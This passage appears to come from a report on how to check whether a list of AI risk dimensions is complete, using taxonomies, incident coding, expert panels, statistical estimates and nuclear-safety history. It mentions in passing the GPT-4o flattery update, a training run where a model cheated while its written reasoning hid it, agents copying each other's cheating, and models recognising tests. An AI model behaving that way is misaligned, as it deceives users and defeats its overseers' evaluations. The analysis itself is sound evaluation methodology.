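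The GPT-4o case fits his view well, because OpenAI knew about the risk but had no test for it. This case doesn't show that most gaps are like it, because investigators can find old warnings only about dangers that someone had thought of, and people notice some failures much sooner than others. Users recognised the flattery within days. Google found the silent cheating only because it analysed an old training run, and other developers may have had similar runs that nobody has examined.

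## How can a chosen set of dimensions be tested?

Evaluators can look for gaps in a list of risk dimensions before an accident reveals them. They can compare the list with other lists, recorded incidents and experts' opinions. They can also check whether its entries measure different things, and estimate how many risks remain undiscovered. A list that passes all these tests may still be incomplete, because the tests all start from risks people have already thought of, reported or measured.

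### Comparing the list with other taxonomies

Evaluators can test their list of dimensions by comparing it with a large taxonomy of risks and marking every category the list covers. For each unmarked category, they either add a dimension or write down why the category doesn't matter for their decision.

The MIT AI Risk Repository suits this purpose because researchers built it from other people's taxonomies. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify the risks of AI in general. The searches returned 17,288 documents. Two people screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and moved promising documents to the front of the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant documents in a row, and they left 9,343 documents unscreened. They found 43 documents that qualified, and experts'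 later suggestions raised the number to 74.

The researchers then copied out all 1,725 categories of risk in these documents. To sort them, they started with an existing taxonomy of six areas of risk from language models. Whenever risks didn't fit, they changed the taxonomy and tried again, until every relevant risk fit. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and poor governance, including reckless competition between developers. The final taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

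The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual frameworks range from 1 to 20. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that coverage was about the same when the repository opened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the early size of the collection.

| | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 43 | 74 |
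| Risk categories taken from them | About 770 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average coverage | 34% | 33% |
| Best coverage | 70% | 83% |

The collection more than doubled, but the classification gained only one subdomain, multi-agent risks. This subdomain was added when the number of frameworks reached 65, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. Such slow growth could mean that the classification is nearly complete, or that its subdomains are so broad that almost any risk fits into one of them.

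The second explanation is at least partly right. One subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers weapons development, hacking, AI development, persuasion, deception and several other things. All three of OpenAI's tracked categories fit into it, and so does persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. An evaluator who compared lists at this level would therefore have marked the subdomain as covered both before and after the change. Comparing a list with the individual risks inside each subdomain is better, although it takes much longer.

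The comparison can't reveal a risk that nobody has published. The repository also leaves out documents in other languages and documents about a single sector, so the clinic with the messaging agent would need to add medical taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that there is no obvious way to identify one taxonomy as universally correct.

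Adding more documents is of limited help because people who write about AI risks read each other's work. Researchers have mapped over 1,000 laws and policy documents to several taxonomies, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists AI welfare and multi-agent risks among the subdomains that the fewest of these documents cover. Both are also rare in the 74 frameworks, where AI welfare appears in 3% and multi-agent risks in 7%.

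### Sorting recorded incidents

Evaluators can test their list against a database of things that have gone wrong, a check that depends less on what experts find interesting. They try to place each incident under an entry on the list and count the ones that fit nowhere. The main public sources are the AI Incident Database, a similar repository called AIAAIC, and a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). People curate the first two by hand, while the OECD monitor groups news reports automatically.

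In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to the lists of risks that companies write for investors. Companies on American stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used language models to sort 9,001 incidents, and the AI risks in companies' filings, into the 24 MIT subdomains. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident by at least one company involved. In half of these cases, no such company had disclosed the incident's type of risk at either time.

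The gaps reflected the purpose of the lists. Companies missed 33% of system failures, such as security flaws and false information from chatbots, which can cost them money directly, but 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The overall share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. Evaluators should therefore count missed incidents separately for each kind of harm, since a low overall share can hide a category that the list leaves out almost entirely.

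The result also depends on how broad the categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with coarser ones:

| What counted as a match | Share of incidents missed |
|---|---|
| The same one of 24 subdomains | 50% |
| The same one of seven domains | 42% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% |

A framework's writers could halve their failure rate this way without learning anything new about risk.

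Forcing every incident into a category can also make the result misleadingly good. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected risks from developers' model documentation and sorted them under two taxonomies. One taxonomy had no category for technical failures, so many of them were placed under "representation and toxicity", which accounted for more than 62% of the total. Counting unassigned risks would not have revealed the problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which people and language models also had to choose exactly one category per incident. Evaluators can avoid this problem by offering "none of these" as an answer and reading every case that receives it.

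In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents and identified 41 kinds of harm, one of which was missing from the earlier taxonomies they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems". For example, a flood of machine-written stories led several magazines to close their submission pages. Finding only one new harm out of 41 suggests that the earlier taxonomies covered the kinds of event that reach incident databases fairly well.

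The result was worse for incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,331 of them. The broad categories of earlier taxonomies mostly fit, but the researchers had to add narrower types, mainly sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates who had never used it. A test of how the app treats its users would not have covered these girls. Someone checking a general list should therefore try it on incidents affecting several specific groups, because a type of harm that is rare overall may be common in one group.

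Such counts are limited by missing detail and by disagreement between coders. For 8.4% of the incidents involving children, the reports contained too little detail to say what harm the individual child had suffered, so these cases are not evidence for or against a gap. Before discussion, Jiao and colleagues' agreement on a sample was 0.73 for kinds of harm and 0.67 for causes, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the convention they cite, figures between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

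#### Which incidents reach the databases?

A bigger problem is that the databases contain only what somebody reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count depends on how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. News reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English and neglect gradual or widespread ones. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data.

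Socioeconomic and environmental harms show how strong the bias can be. More than 75% of the frameworks in the MIT repository discuss them, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has no more than three such incidents in any year. Job losses and carbon emissions are seldom recorded as incidents because they don't happen at one specific time.

Even sources that use the same categories can differ widely in how common each type of incident is. In the tracker, recent incidents involving malicious actors are mostly fraud, scams and targeted attacks, and very few are cyberattacks. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is the second largest, with 18% of incidents, ahead of fraud with 12%. Weapons incidents may account for part of the difference, but an evaluator who used only one source could easily set the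 wrong priorities.

A single database entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised large numbers of cases.

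Incidents therefore give evaluators good reason to add a dimension but little reason to remove one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies without choosing an official one, so evaluators can compare how these classify the same events before trying their own list.

### Asking a panel of experts

Experts may know about dangers that haven't caused an incident yet. A simple way to combine their opinions is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for checking employment tests. Each expert says whether an item is essential. If n of N experts say yes,

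CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If nine out of ten experts call it essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. This result is unlikely to be luck, since ten coin tosses would give nine or more heads only about 1% of the time.

The ratio works well for deciding which entries deserve the most attention, but it is much less suitable for finding omissions, partly because it measures agreement. Suppose one expert on a panel of ten knows from her own research that AI agents copy each other's cheating, and the other nine have never heard of it. The ratio for that item is (1 − 5)/5 = −0.8, so a panel that kept only items with high ratios would delete it.

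A vote could also have removed multi-agent risks. No such vote took place, but counting each of the 74 frameworks in the MIT repository as one vote gives a rough idea of the result. About five of them include multi-agent risks, which would give a ratio of (5 − 37)/37, or about −0.86. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents suggest that deleting the item would have been a mistake. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the frameworks were about chatbots or came out before companies used teams of agents.

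The choice of experts matters too. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers mention in their models' documentation with those in the MIT repository, which come mainly from researchers, and with 869 incidents:

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
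| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

These are shares of attention, so they don't show that anyone would have left malicious use off a list. But a panel of only developers would probably underrate it, because developers know how a model fails when they test it and have less reason to know how a fraudster would use it. Researchers' greater interest in overreliance may be justified, since incident databases tend to miss slow harms. A panel with both groups, plus fraud investigators, teachers or nurses depending on the system, would share fewer blind spots.

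A panel can rate only the items it is shown. Organisers can partly solve this by asking each expert privately what the list should contain before showing it to anyone, then adding all the suggestions and holding the vote. They should investigate a suggestion that only one person made, even if it loses badly, because an omission is something most people didn't think of.

### Checking whether the dimensions are distinct

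A long list of dimensions may contain several names for the same thing. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, can help detect this. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply it to AI, with benchmarks in place of test questions and models in place of the people answering them. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on another, a shared ability may explain both scores.

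In the simplest version, with one shared ability,

xᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j, fᵢ is the model's level of the shared ability, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is specific to that score. The number λⱼ, called a loading, shows how strongly the benchmark depends on the shared ability. If all the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

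*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies the method to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark's loading on that factor was above 0.76, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. A developer who reports all ten scores therefore gives readers much less information than the number of scores suggests.

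Other recent analyses find more factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions with 1 to 12 underlying abilities and settles on four, which are correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports five factors in a set of difficult tasks called BBH. After removing differences due to model size, it finds weak support for a sixth factor. The largest factor shrinks by about 20%, so some of the apparent overlap between tasks was due to bigger models doing better at most things.

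The number of factors therefore depends on the benchmarks, the models and the statistical choices. This sort of analysis can show that two tests are nearly interchangeable for the models in the sample, which is useful when each test is expensive, but it cannot establish that there are really one, four or five kinds of ability.

Evaluators should be careful about dropping a test for a danger, even when its scores closely track those of another test. Suppose that scores for hacking and for laboratory biology have a correlation of 0.9 across past models, and a developer stops testing biology to save money. Its next model gets extra training on laboratory protocols. A biology test would have shown a large increase, but the hacking score hardly moves, so the developer releases a more dangerous model than it realises. The two dangers also need different safeguards, even if their scores are correlated.

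Factor analysis can't find a dimension that none of the tests measure. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If no column measures flattery, the results are the same whether or not the models flatter their users. OpenAI could have run a perfect factor analysis on its release tests in April 2025 without learning anything about the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

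Factor analysis also requires scores from many models. The analysis of 156 models used only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 of them, because small samples give unreliable factors. A developer that runs its most sensitive tests only on its own models may have results for only a dozen models.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Sometimes the overlap between two searches gives a clue to how much both of them missed. Suppose two teams separately analyse the clinic's messaging agent. Team A lists 20 hazards, Team B lists 15, and 10 hazards are on both lists. Team B found 10 of Team A's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of the hazards that exist. If its 15 are half of the total, the total is 30. In general,

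total ≈ (A's hazards × B's hazards) / hazards on both lists = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about five remain unfound. The two teams at the chemical plant in the previous section each found 20 hazards, with 12 in common, which gives an estimate of about 33 in total. They found 28 different hazards, so both teams missed the same five or so.

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals, and software engineers adopted it for inspections in the early 1990s. Several people read the same document separately, and the overlap between the defects they find suggests how many are left. Engineers can later compare the estimate with the defects that turn up in use, but this comparison is harder for hazards that may take decades to cause an accident.

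The estimate is sensitive to small decisions about whether two hazards are the same, such as "the agent misreads the dose" and "the renewal is for the wrong strength." If the clinic's teams had counted 12 matches, the estimate would be 25 hazards, with two still unfound. With eight matches, it would be 37 or 38, with ten or eleven unfound.

Shared blind spots cause a more serious error. Suppose the clinic really has 50 hazards, but 20 of them arise because family members share accounts. Both teams assume that every message comes from the patient, so neither can find these 20. The missed hazards affect none of the three numbers in the formula, and the estimate stays at 30.

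The estimate can be too low even if each team has some chance of finding every hazard. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 obvious hazards and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. On average, each team lists 20 hazards, and 13.6 appear on both lists. The formula gives about 29 hazards, although there are 40. The obvious hazards create most of the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

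The formula can also greatly overestimate the number of unknown hazards if one team examines only the software and the other only the staff's procedures, because their lists will hardly overlap. Both teams therefore need to cover the whole system, ideally with different backgrounds and methods. Using two runs of the same language model as the teams would be an especially poor choice, because each run would miss nearly all the hazards that the other missed.

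#### The chance that the next incident is new

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident in a stream will be of a kind nobody has seen. This is roughly the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of incidents so far. If six kinds appear exactly once among 200 incidents, the estimated chance is 6/200, or 3%.

To see why, suppose one of the 200 incidents is removed at random. There is a 3% chance that it is one of the six, in which case the other 199 include no incident of the same kind. The next incident is in a similar position, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 3%.

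The formula can easily mislead when applied to real data. Li and colleagues published counts for 14 ways their incidents came about, such as malicious use or hallucination (a model presenting false information as fact). The rarest, failure of commonsense reasoning, appeared twice. Since none appeared only once, the estimated chance of a new kind is zero.

That is clearly too low. Jiao and colleagues later classified the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They attributed it to overreliance or a misleadingly human-like design, which isn't among the 14. Their incidents covered a wider range of AI systems, but Li and colleagues were studying companion chatbots.

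One likely reason for the zero is that researchers who build categories from incidents tend to merge the rare ones. For example, Li and colleagues sorted incidents by what the system had produced, and merged computer code into text because only three incidents involved code. Merging makes the table tidier, but it can remove the categories that appear only once, which the formula needs. An evaluator who wants to use Good–Turing should set the categories before counting and keep the rare ones separate.

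Reporting bias makes the estimate too low, just as shared blind spots do for the two teams. Suppose 20% of harmful events are of kinds that never reach the database, perhaps because they are gradual. The 3% then applies only to the other 80%, so the chance that the next harmful event is of an unrecorded kind is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%.

The formula should work better for automated cars, whose sensors can record every trip, including those that no journalist reports. An engineer could sort the situations a car meets into kinds and count how often a new kind appears. But even a reliable estimate of 3% would measure only how often new kinds appear, not how much harm they do. One new kind of fatal crash might be intolerable even though three new kinds of minor scrape in the next hundred events would be acceptable.

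### Which tests work best together?

The tests differ in which of the three kinds of gap they can find: a missing dimension, a dangerous combination, or an inadequate test for a dimension.

| Test | Missing dimension | Dangerous combination | Inadequate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other taxonomies | Yes, if someone has published it | Rarely | No |
| Incidents | Yes, if someone has reported it | Yes, if an incident can have several labels | Yes, if evaluators look up the earlier test results |
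| Expert panel | Yes, if experts can add items | Yes, if someone asks about pairs | Yes, if experts see the tests |
| Factor analysis | No | No | Sometimes, if two tests of one dimension disagree |
| Estimates of the unseen | A number without names | A number, if teams list combinations | No |

A sensible procedure would start with two teams listing hazards separately, before either has seen the framework or any taxonomy, because people who have just read a list tend to think in its categories. The evaluators would then compare the two lists, estimate what is missing, and check the combined list against the MIT repository. Finally, the panel would add items and set priorities.

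Incident coding deserves the most effort because, with small changes, it can find all three kinds of gap. Besides offering "none of these" as an option, evaluators should record every cause that contributed to an incident. Li and colleagues did this, and found that hallucination and improper use often occurred together when lawyers filed citations in court without checking them and a chatbot had invented them. Neither cause would have produced the harm alone. Jiao and colleagues counted only one main cause for each incident, so their totals can't show such pairs.

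For each incident, evaluators should also check how the system scored on the relevant test before release. A bad incident after a good score suggests that the test is inadequate, even if the dimension was on the list. Using two different measures for each important dimension can reveal the same problem earlier. In Google's training run, for example, the model's solutions showed that its written reasoning had become an unreliable way to detect cheating.

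This combination is still weak at detecting gradual harms, which rarely become incidents and which a team studying a system for a week may not notice. Evaluators have to measure these harms directly and repeatedly, as the clinic could by testing its nurses with made-up emergencies.

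## Can any finite set of dimensions be complete?

A finite list of risk dimensions can be complete. For example, "harm to people" and "everything else" together cover every risk. It is harder to show that a list is complete when its entries are narrow enough to test. Engineers argued about this problem for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and they raised many of the points people now make about AI evaluations.

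### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. This led to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a three-year, $3 million project under the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No commercial reactor had had a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. To estimate the chance of one, the team combined fault trees with event trees, which start from one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follow what could happen next.

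A real reactor has perhaps billions of paths through such trees. The team kept only a fairly small number that it considered significant. Critics objected, as Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, that the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so every analysis is incomplete. They were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of, so more careful work on the listed accidents could never satisfy them.

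Entries like "pipe break" are categories, so a finite list can cover an infinite set of accidents. The critics mainly object that nobody can tell whether the entries together leave a gap.

### What counts as complete enough?

In 1977 the NRC, by then the regulator, set up a group of seven experts to review the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) agreed with the critics that completeness in a mathematical sense is impossible. They asked analysts instead to show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted". They called an omission significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

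This is an odd standard of sufficiency because it isn't tied to a decision. Doubling the risk hardly matters if the listed total is a hundredth of the acceptable limit, but it should stop the project if the total is 60% of that limit.

The group divided the question of completeness into four:

| Question | The group's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the analysts know enough to write down every significant sequence of events? | Nobody had found a missing one, but one could turn up at any time |
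| Did they stop calculating too soon? | Probably not, though the group hadn't checked the figures itself |
| Can the method handle several failures that cut across different trees? | Yes in principle, and the study had found some |
| Are reactors too complex for a useful estimate of the total risk? | The members disagreed |

The more confident members pointed out that in three years nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred years in total, long enough for early signs of an overlooked kind of accident to appear. The only possible sign was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten.

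Others had what the group called "a nagging uncertainty". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the total probability of all accident sequences, known and unknown, was far below the limit that the accident record alone could establish.

An example with invented numbers supports von Hippel. Suppose the listed sequences add up to one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years:

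| True risk of a melt per reactor-year | Chance of no melt in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the list omits nothing) | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 (omissions double the risk) | 95% |
| 1 in 2,000 (omissions raise it tenfold) | 78% |

A clean record is likely in all three cases, so it can't establish that the list meets the factor-of-two standard or even comes close. The study's own calculations couldn't establish this either. Their stated uncertainty was a factor of five, which Lewis and colleagues thought was too small, and an omission that doubled the risk would fall within that range.

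Later experience supported the doubters. Benjamin and colleagues reported a core melt rate several times higher than the study predicted. The difference doesn't show how much was due to sequences missing from the list and how much to underestimated probabilities for the listed ones.

### Three Mile Island

The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings and told its staff to use the new kind of analysis cautiously. Two months later, in March 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The 1975 study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident involved both. Six months before the accident, the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect those findings.

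The accident renewed interest in the method. According to the NRC history, by 1982 the agency's chairman considered it important for licensing, setting requirements and choosing research. This was reasonable, because using an incomplete list is better than ignoring it.

The accident is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. If half of the total risk came from unlisted sequences, the first accident would still have had a 50% chance of being a listed kind. Someone who began with even odds between "the list is complete" and "half the risk is missing" should therefore have moved only to two to one in favor of completeness. "Small leak plus operator error" is also a broad description, so it matches more accidents than a specific one would.

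### A category for everything else

In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick responded to critics who asked "what about the things you haven't thought of?" by adding one more category, sₙ₊₁, to a list of *N* scenarios. This category contains every scenario that isn't on the list, which makes the list logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick, but argue that it replaces the critics' question with one that analysts can try to answer, which is how probable the residual category is.

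They suggest using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that no event in the residual category has happened yet. They don't give a worked example, but a standard version describes the analyst's beliefs about an unknown rate with a Gamma distribution. This has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and works roughly as if the analyst had already seen *a* events in *b* years. After *k* real events in *T* years, the average estimate is

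mean rate = (a + k) / (b + T)

An analyst who wants the data to do most of the work might start from Gamma(0.5, 0). If 500 system-years have passed without an unlisted event,

mean rate = (0.5 + 0) / (0 + 500) = 0.001

or one event per 1,000 system-years. The same calculation gives a 95% chance that the true rate is below about 0.0038.

This is a real improvement on having no number, but the 0.5 in the numerator comes entirely from the analyst's starting assumption. Gamma(1, 0), also a reasonable choice, would double the answer to 0.002.

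The estimate is also too high to be much use for very rare disasters. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 20,000 per year, a residual of 1 in 1,000 is 20 times the listed risk. Lowering it to match would take 10,000 system-years without a surprise. So even if the method works perfectly, it may show only that nobody has enough experience to call the list sufficient.

Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk also requires a level of damage for each scenario, and it's hard to know what level to assign to "other", because an unlisted event could jam a door or kill a thousand people. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) run into the same difficulty in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on catastrophic risks from AI. They use a simple insurance model that adds up the losses from events that arrive at random, and nobody can specify the size of those losses without some idea of what could go wrong.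 An analyst can partly avoid this problem by counting only unlisted events above a threshold, such as 50 deaths, but this gives only the rate of those events, not how bad the worst of them might be.

### Why the count is always zero

A more serious flaw in the evidence is that *k* would be zero however many surprises there had been. Kaplan and Garrick explain that it is zero at every plant because "if such a scenario had occurred, we would have added it to the list". The zeros therefore can't be used to estimate how likely future surprises are.

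Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of accident that nobody has listed, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per system-year. Together they cause about one accident every 100 system-years. In 500 system-years about five happen, and the analysts add those five kinds to the list. The other 995 kinds still cause almost one accident every 100 system-years. But because the five accidents now count as listed kinds, the analysts count zero events in "other" and estimate one per 1,000 system-years, which is about ten times too low. Five more accidents of unlisted kinds in the next 500 system-years are evidence that the estimate should rise, but it falls to one per 2,000, while the true rate has hardly changed.

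A defender could correctly reply that the kinds of accident now in the category haven't happened, and sometimes that is enough. If all five accidents had been of the same kind, adding that kind to the list would have solved the whole problem, and zero would be a fair count of what remained. The calculation fails when the surprises keep being of different kinds, a pattern the Good–Turing estimate is also sensitive to.

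A better procedure is to fix the list on one date and count every later event that wasn't on it. In the example with 1,000 kinds, this gives (0.5 + 5)/500 = 0.011, close to the true rate. Someone could do the same with an AI company's framework by taking the version from April 2025 and counting the serious incidents since then that fit none of its entries. The company would have to avoid deciding afterwards that a surprise had been on the list, an easy mistake with entries as broad as "cybersecurity".

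### Does past experience apply to a new model?

The 500 system-years have to come from systems similar to the one being assessed, and similarity is a matter of judgement even for reactors. The 1975 study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had a device that automatically stopped certain pumps, which made the calculated chance of a melt after one type of fault ten times lower. Many of the other reactors didn't have the device.

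AI developers replace their systems every few months, and a new model may be able to do things that the old one couldn't. One way to allow for this is to count each year of experience with older models as only a fraction of a year:

| How much a year with older models counts | Effective experience | Estimated rate of unlisted events |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 500 years | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| One tenth | 50 years | 1 in 100 |
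| One hundredth | 5 years | 1 in 10 |
| Not at all | 0 years | No answer (0.5 divided by 0) |

The calculation doesn't determine which row the analyst should use. New risks also don't always need a new heading. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in much more text at once and so learns new tasks better from its instructions, which could change the danger under every existing heading.

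Running many copies of a model for a short time can't replace years of experience with it. A million copies running for one day add up to about 2,700 copy-years, but the copies are identical, so they share the same flaws, and the record covers only one day of events. It won't include misuse that takes a criminal three months to work out.

### Exhaustive but untestable

Adding an "other" category makes any list of dimensions exhaustive, but an evaluator can't test that category because it doesn't specify what to give the model or what would count as failure.

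The clinic with the messaging agent could add a sixth hazard to its five, "any other state that leads to harm". Its staff would recognise a case after a patient had been hurt and none of the first five hazards explained it, but they couldn't write a test for it beforehand. If they thought of a specific case, such as a patient's daughter using her mother's account, they would list it as a new hazard, and "other" would again contain only what nobody had thought of.

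A good test score means less when a hazard is defined broadly, because no set of tests covers all of it. Defining hazards narrowly reduces this problem but leaves more of them in the "other" category.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have long faced a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who warned in the 19th century that two conflicting theories may both fit the known facts, and that there may be a thousand more, equally possible, that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the example of light. An experiment that rules out the theory that light is a stream of particles proves that light is a wave only if it can't be anything else.

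Evaluators often clear an AI model for release by ruling out the dangers on their list one by one and concluding that the model is safe enough. In everyday life this reasoning usually works because people know the alternatives. If the keys aren't in the coat or the bag, they are probably in the door. The reasoning is much less reliable when the alternatives are new.

#### The catch-all hypothesis

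In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories anyone has formulated is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop the idea with the story of a food inspector who assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive.

Suppose she starts with even odds. Five positives are 3.2 million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, so she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives that explanation a starting probability of only 1 in 1,000, the five positives raise it to about 86%. She was almost certain only because she had considered just two explanations. An evaluator who sees a perfect safety score and considers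 only "safe model" and "lucky result" can be misled in the same way if the model has recognised the test.

Shimony advised against assigning a numerical probability to the catch-all hypothesis that "something else is true". Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the catch-all is too vague to provide one. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this difficulty by assuming that unlisted events occur at some constant average rate, which implies how many to expect. This assumption is plausible for old machines that nobody changes but doubtful for AI.

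Without a number for the catch-all, an analyst can compare the listed risks, for instance by finding that a cyberattack is twice as likely as a biological one, but can't say how likely either is overall. Such comparisons are enough to divide up a testing budget, but not to apply a rule that a developer will release a model only if the total risk is below 10 in 10,000.

The philosopher John Earman described a version in which each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 20% and every new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 10%, the second 5% and the third 2.5%. Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because theories get less probability simply for arriving later. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose using a set of probabilities for the catch-all and keeping the ratios between the old theories' probabilities fixed when a new theory arrives.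 *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their method, unlike ordinary Bayesian reasoning, doesn't guarantee that beliefs will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, and offers a repaired version.

#### A list that contains everything

One school of thought denies that there is a problem, at least in theory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) starts from a class that already contains every reasonable hypothesis, so nothing can be missing. Each hypothesis H has the starting probability

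2^(−K(H))

where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. This also penalises explanations that somebody has made up to fit the data, because a program that simply stores the data has to be long.

This works mathematically, but it doesn't help anyone make a list. No program can compute K(H) for every H, and the class may include hypotheses that nobody has ever put into words. Similarly, a library of all possible books would contain a complete list of AI risks, but nobody could tell it apart from the many more lists that are wrong.

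#### Has science run out of alternatives?

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, replies that Stanford gives no evidence that current theories probably have such alternatives. Past scientists' failure to think of alternatives doesn't show that today's theories have them too, since some fields may have found the right answer.

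Ruhmkorff's reply is harder to use in defence of a list of risks, because a list for a new model has no track record, unlike a theory that has survived a century of testing. The early Shuttle flights and the first reactors show that lists for new machines tend to omit or underrate a major risk. The reply has more force for machines that have changed little for decades, such as some rockets.

### What happens when people learn of a new possibility

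*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), describes how beliefs should change when someone discovers a possibility they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning only rules possibilities out. In their model, the set of possibilities grows, and the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one.

Suppose an analyst thinks that if a model causes a disaster, there is a 50% chance it will be through a cyberattack, 30% through a biological weapon and 20% through sabotage. She then learns of a fourth route and gives it 10%. If she keeps the ratios between the other three the same, they fall to 45%, 27% and 18%. This rule doesn't determine the 10% itself. Keeping the ratios may also be wrong if the discovery is evidence about the old routes. For example, learning that AI agents copy each other's cheating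 should probably raise the figure for sabotage more than the one for biological weapons.

Sometimes people know about both the cause and the harm, but not the connection between them. French doctors in Panama put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. Yellow fever would have been on any list of dangers in that hospital, but the doctors didn't know that the bowls helped spread it.

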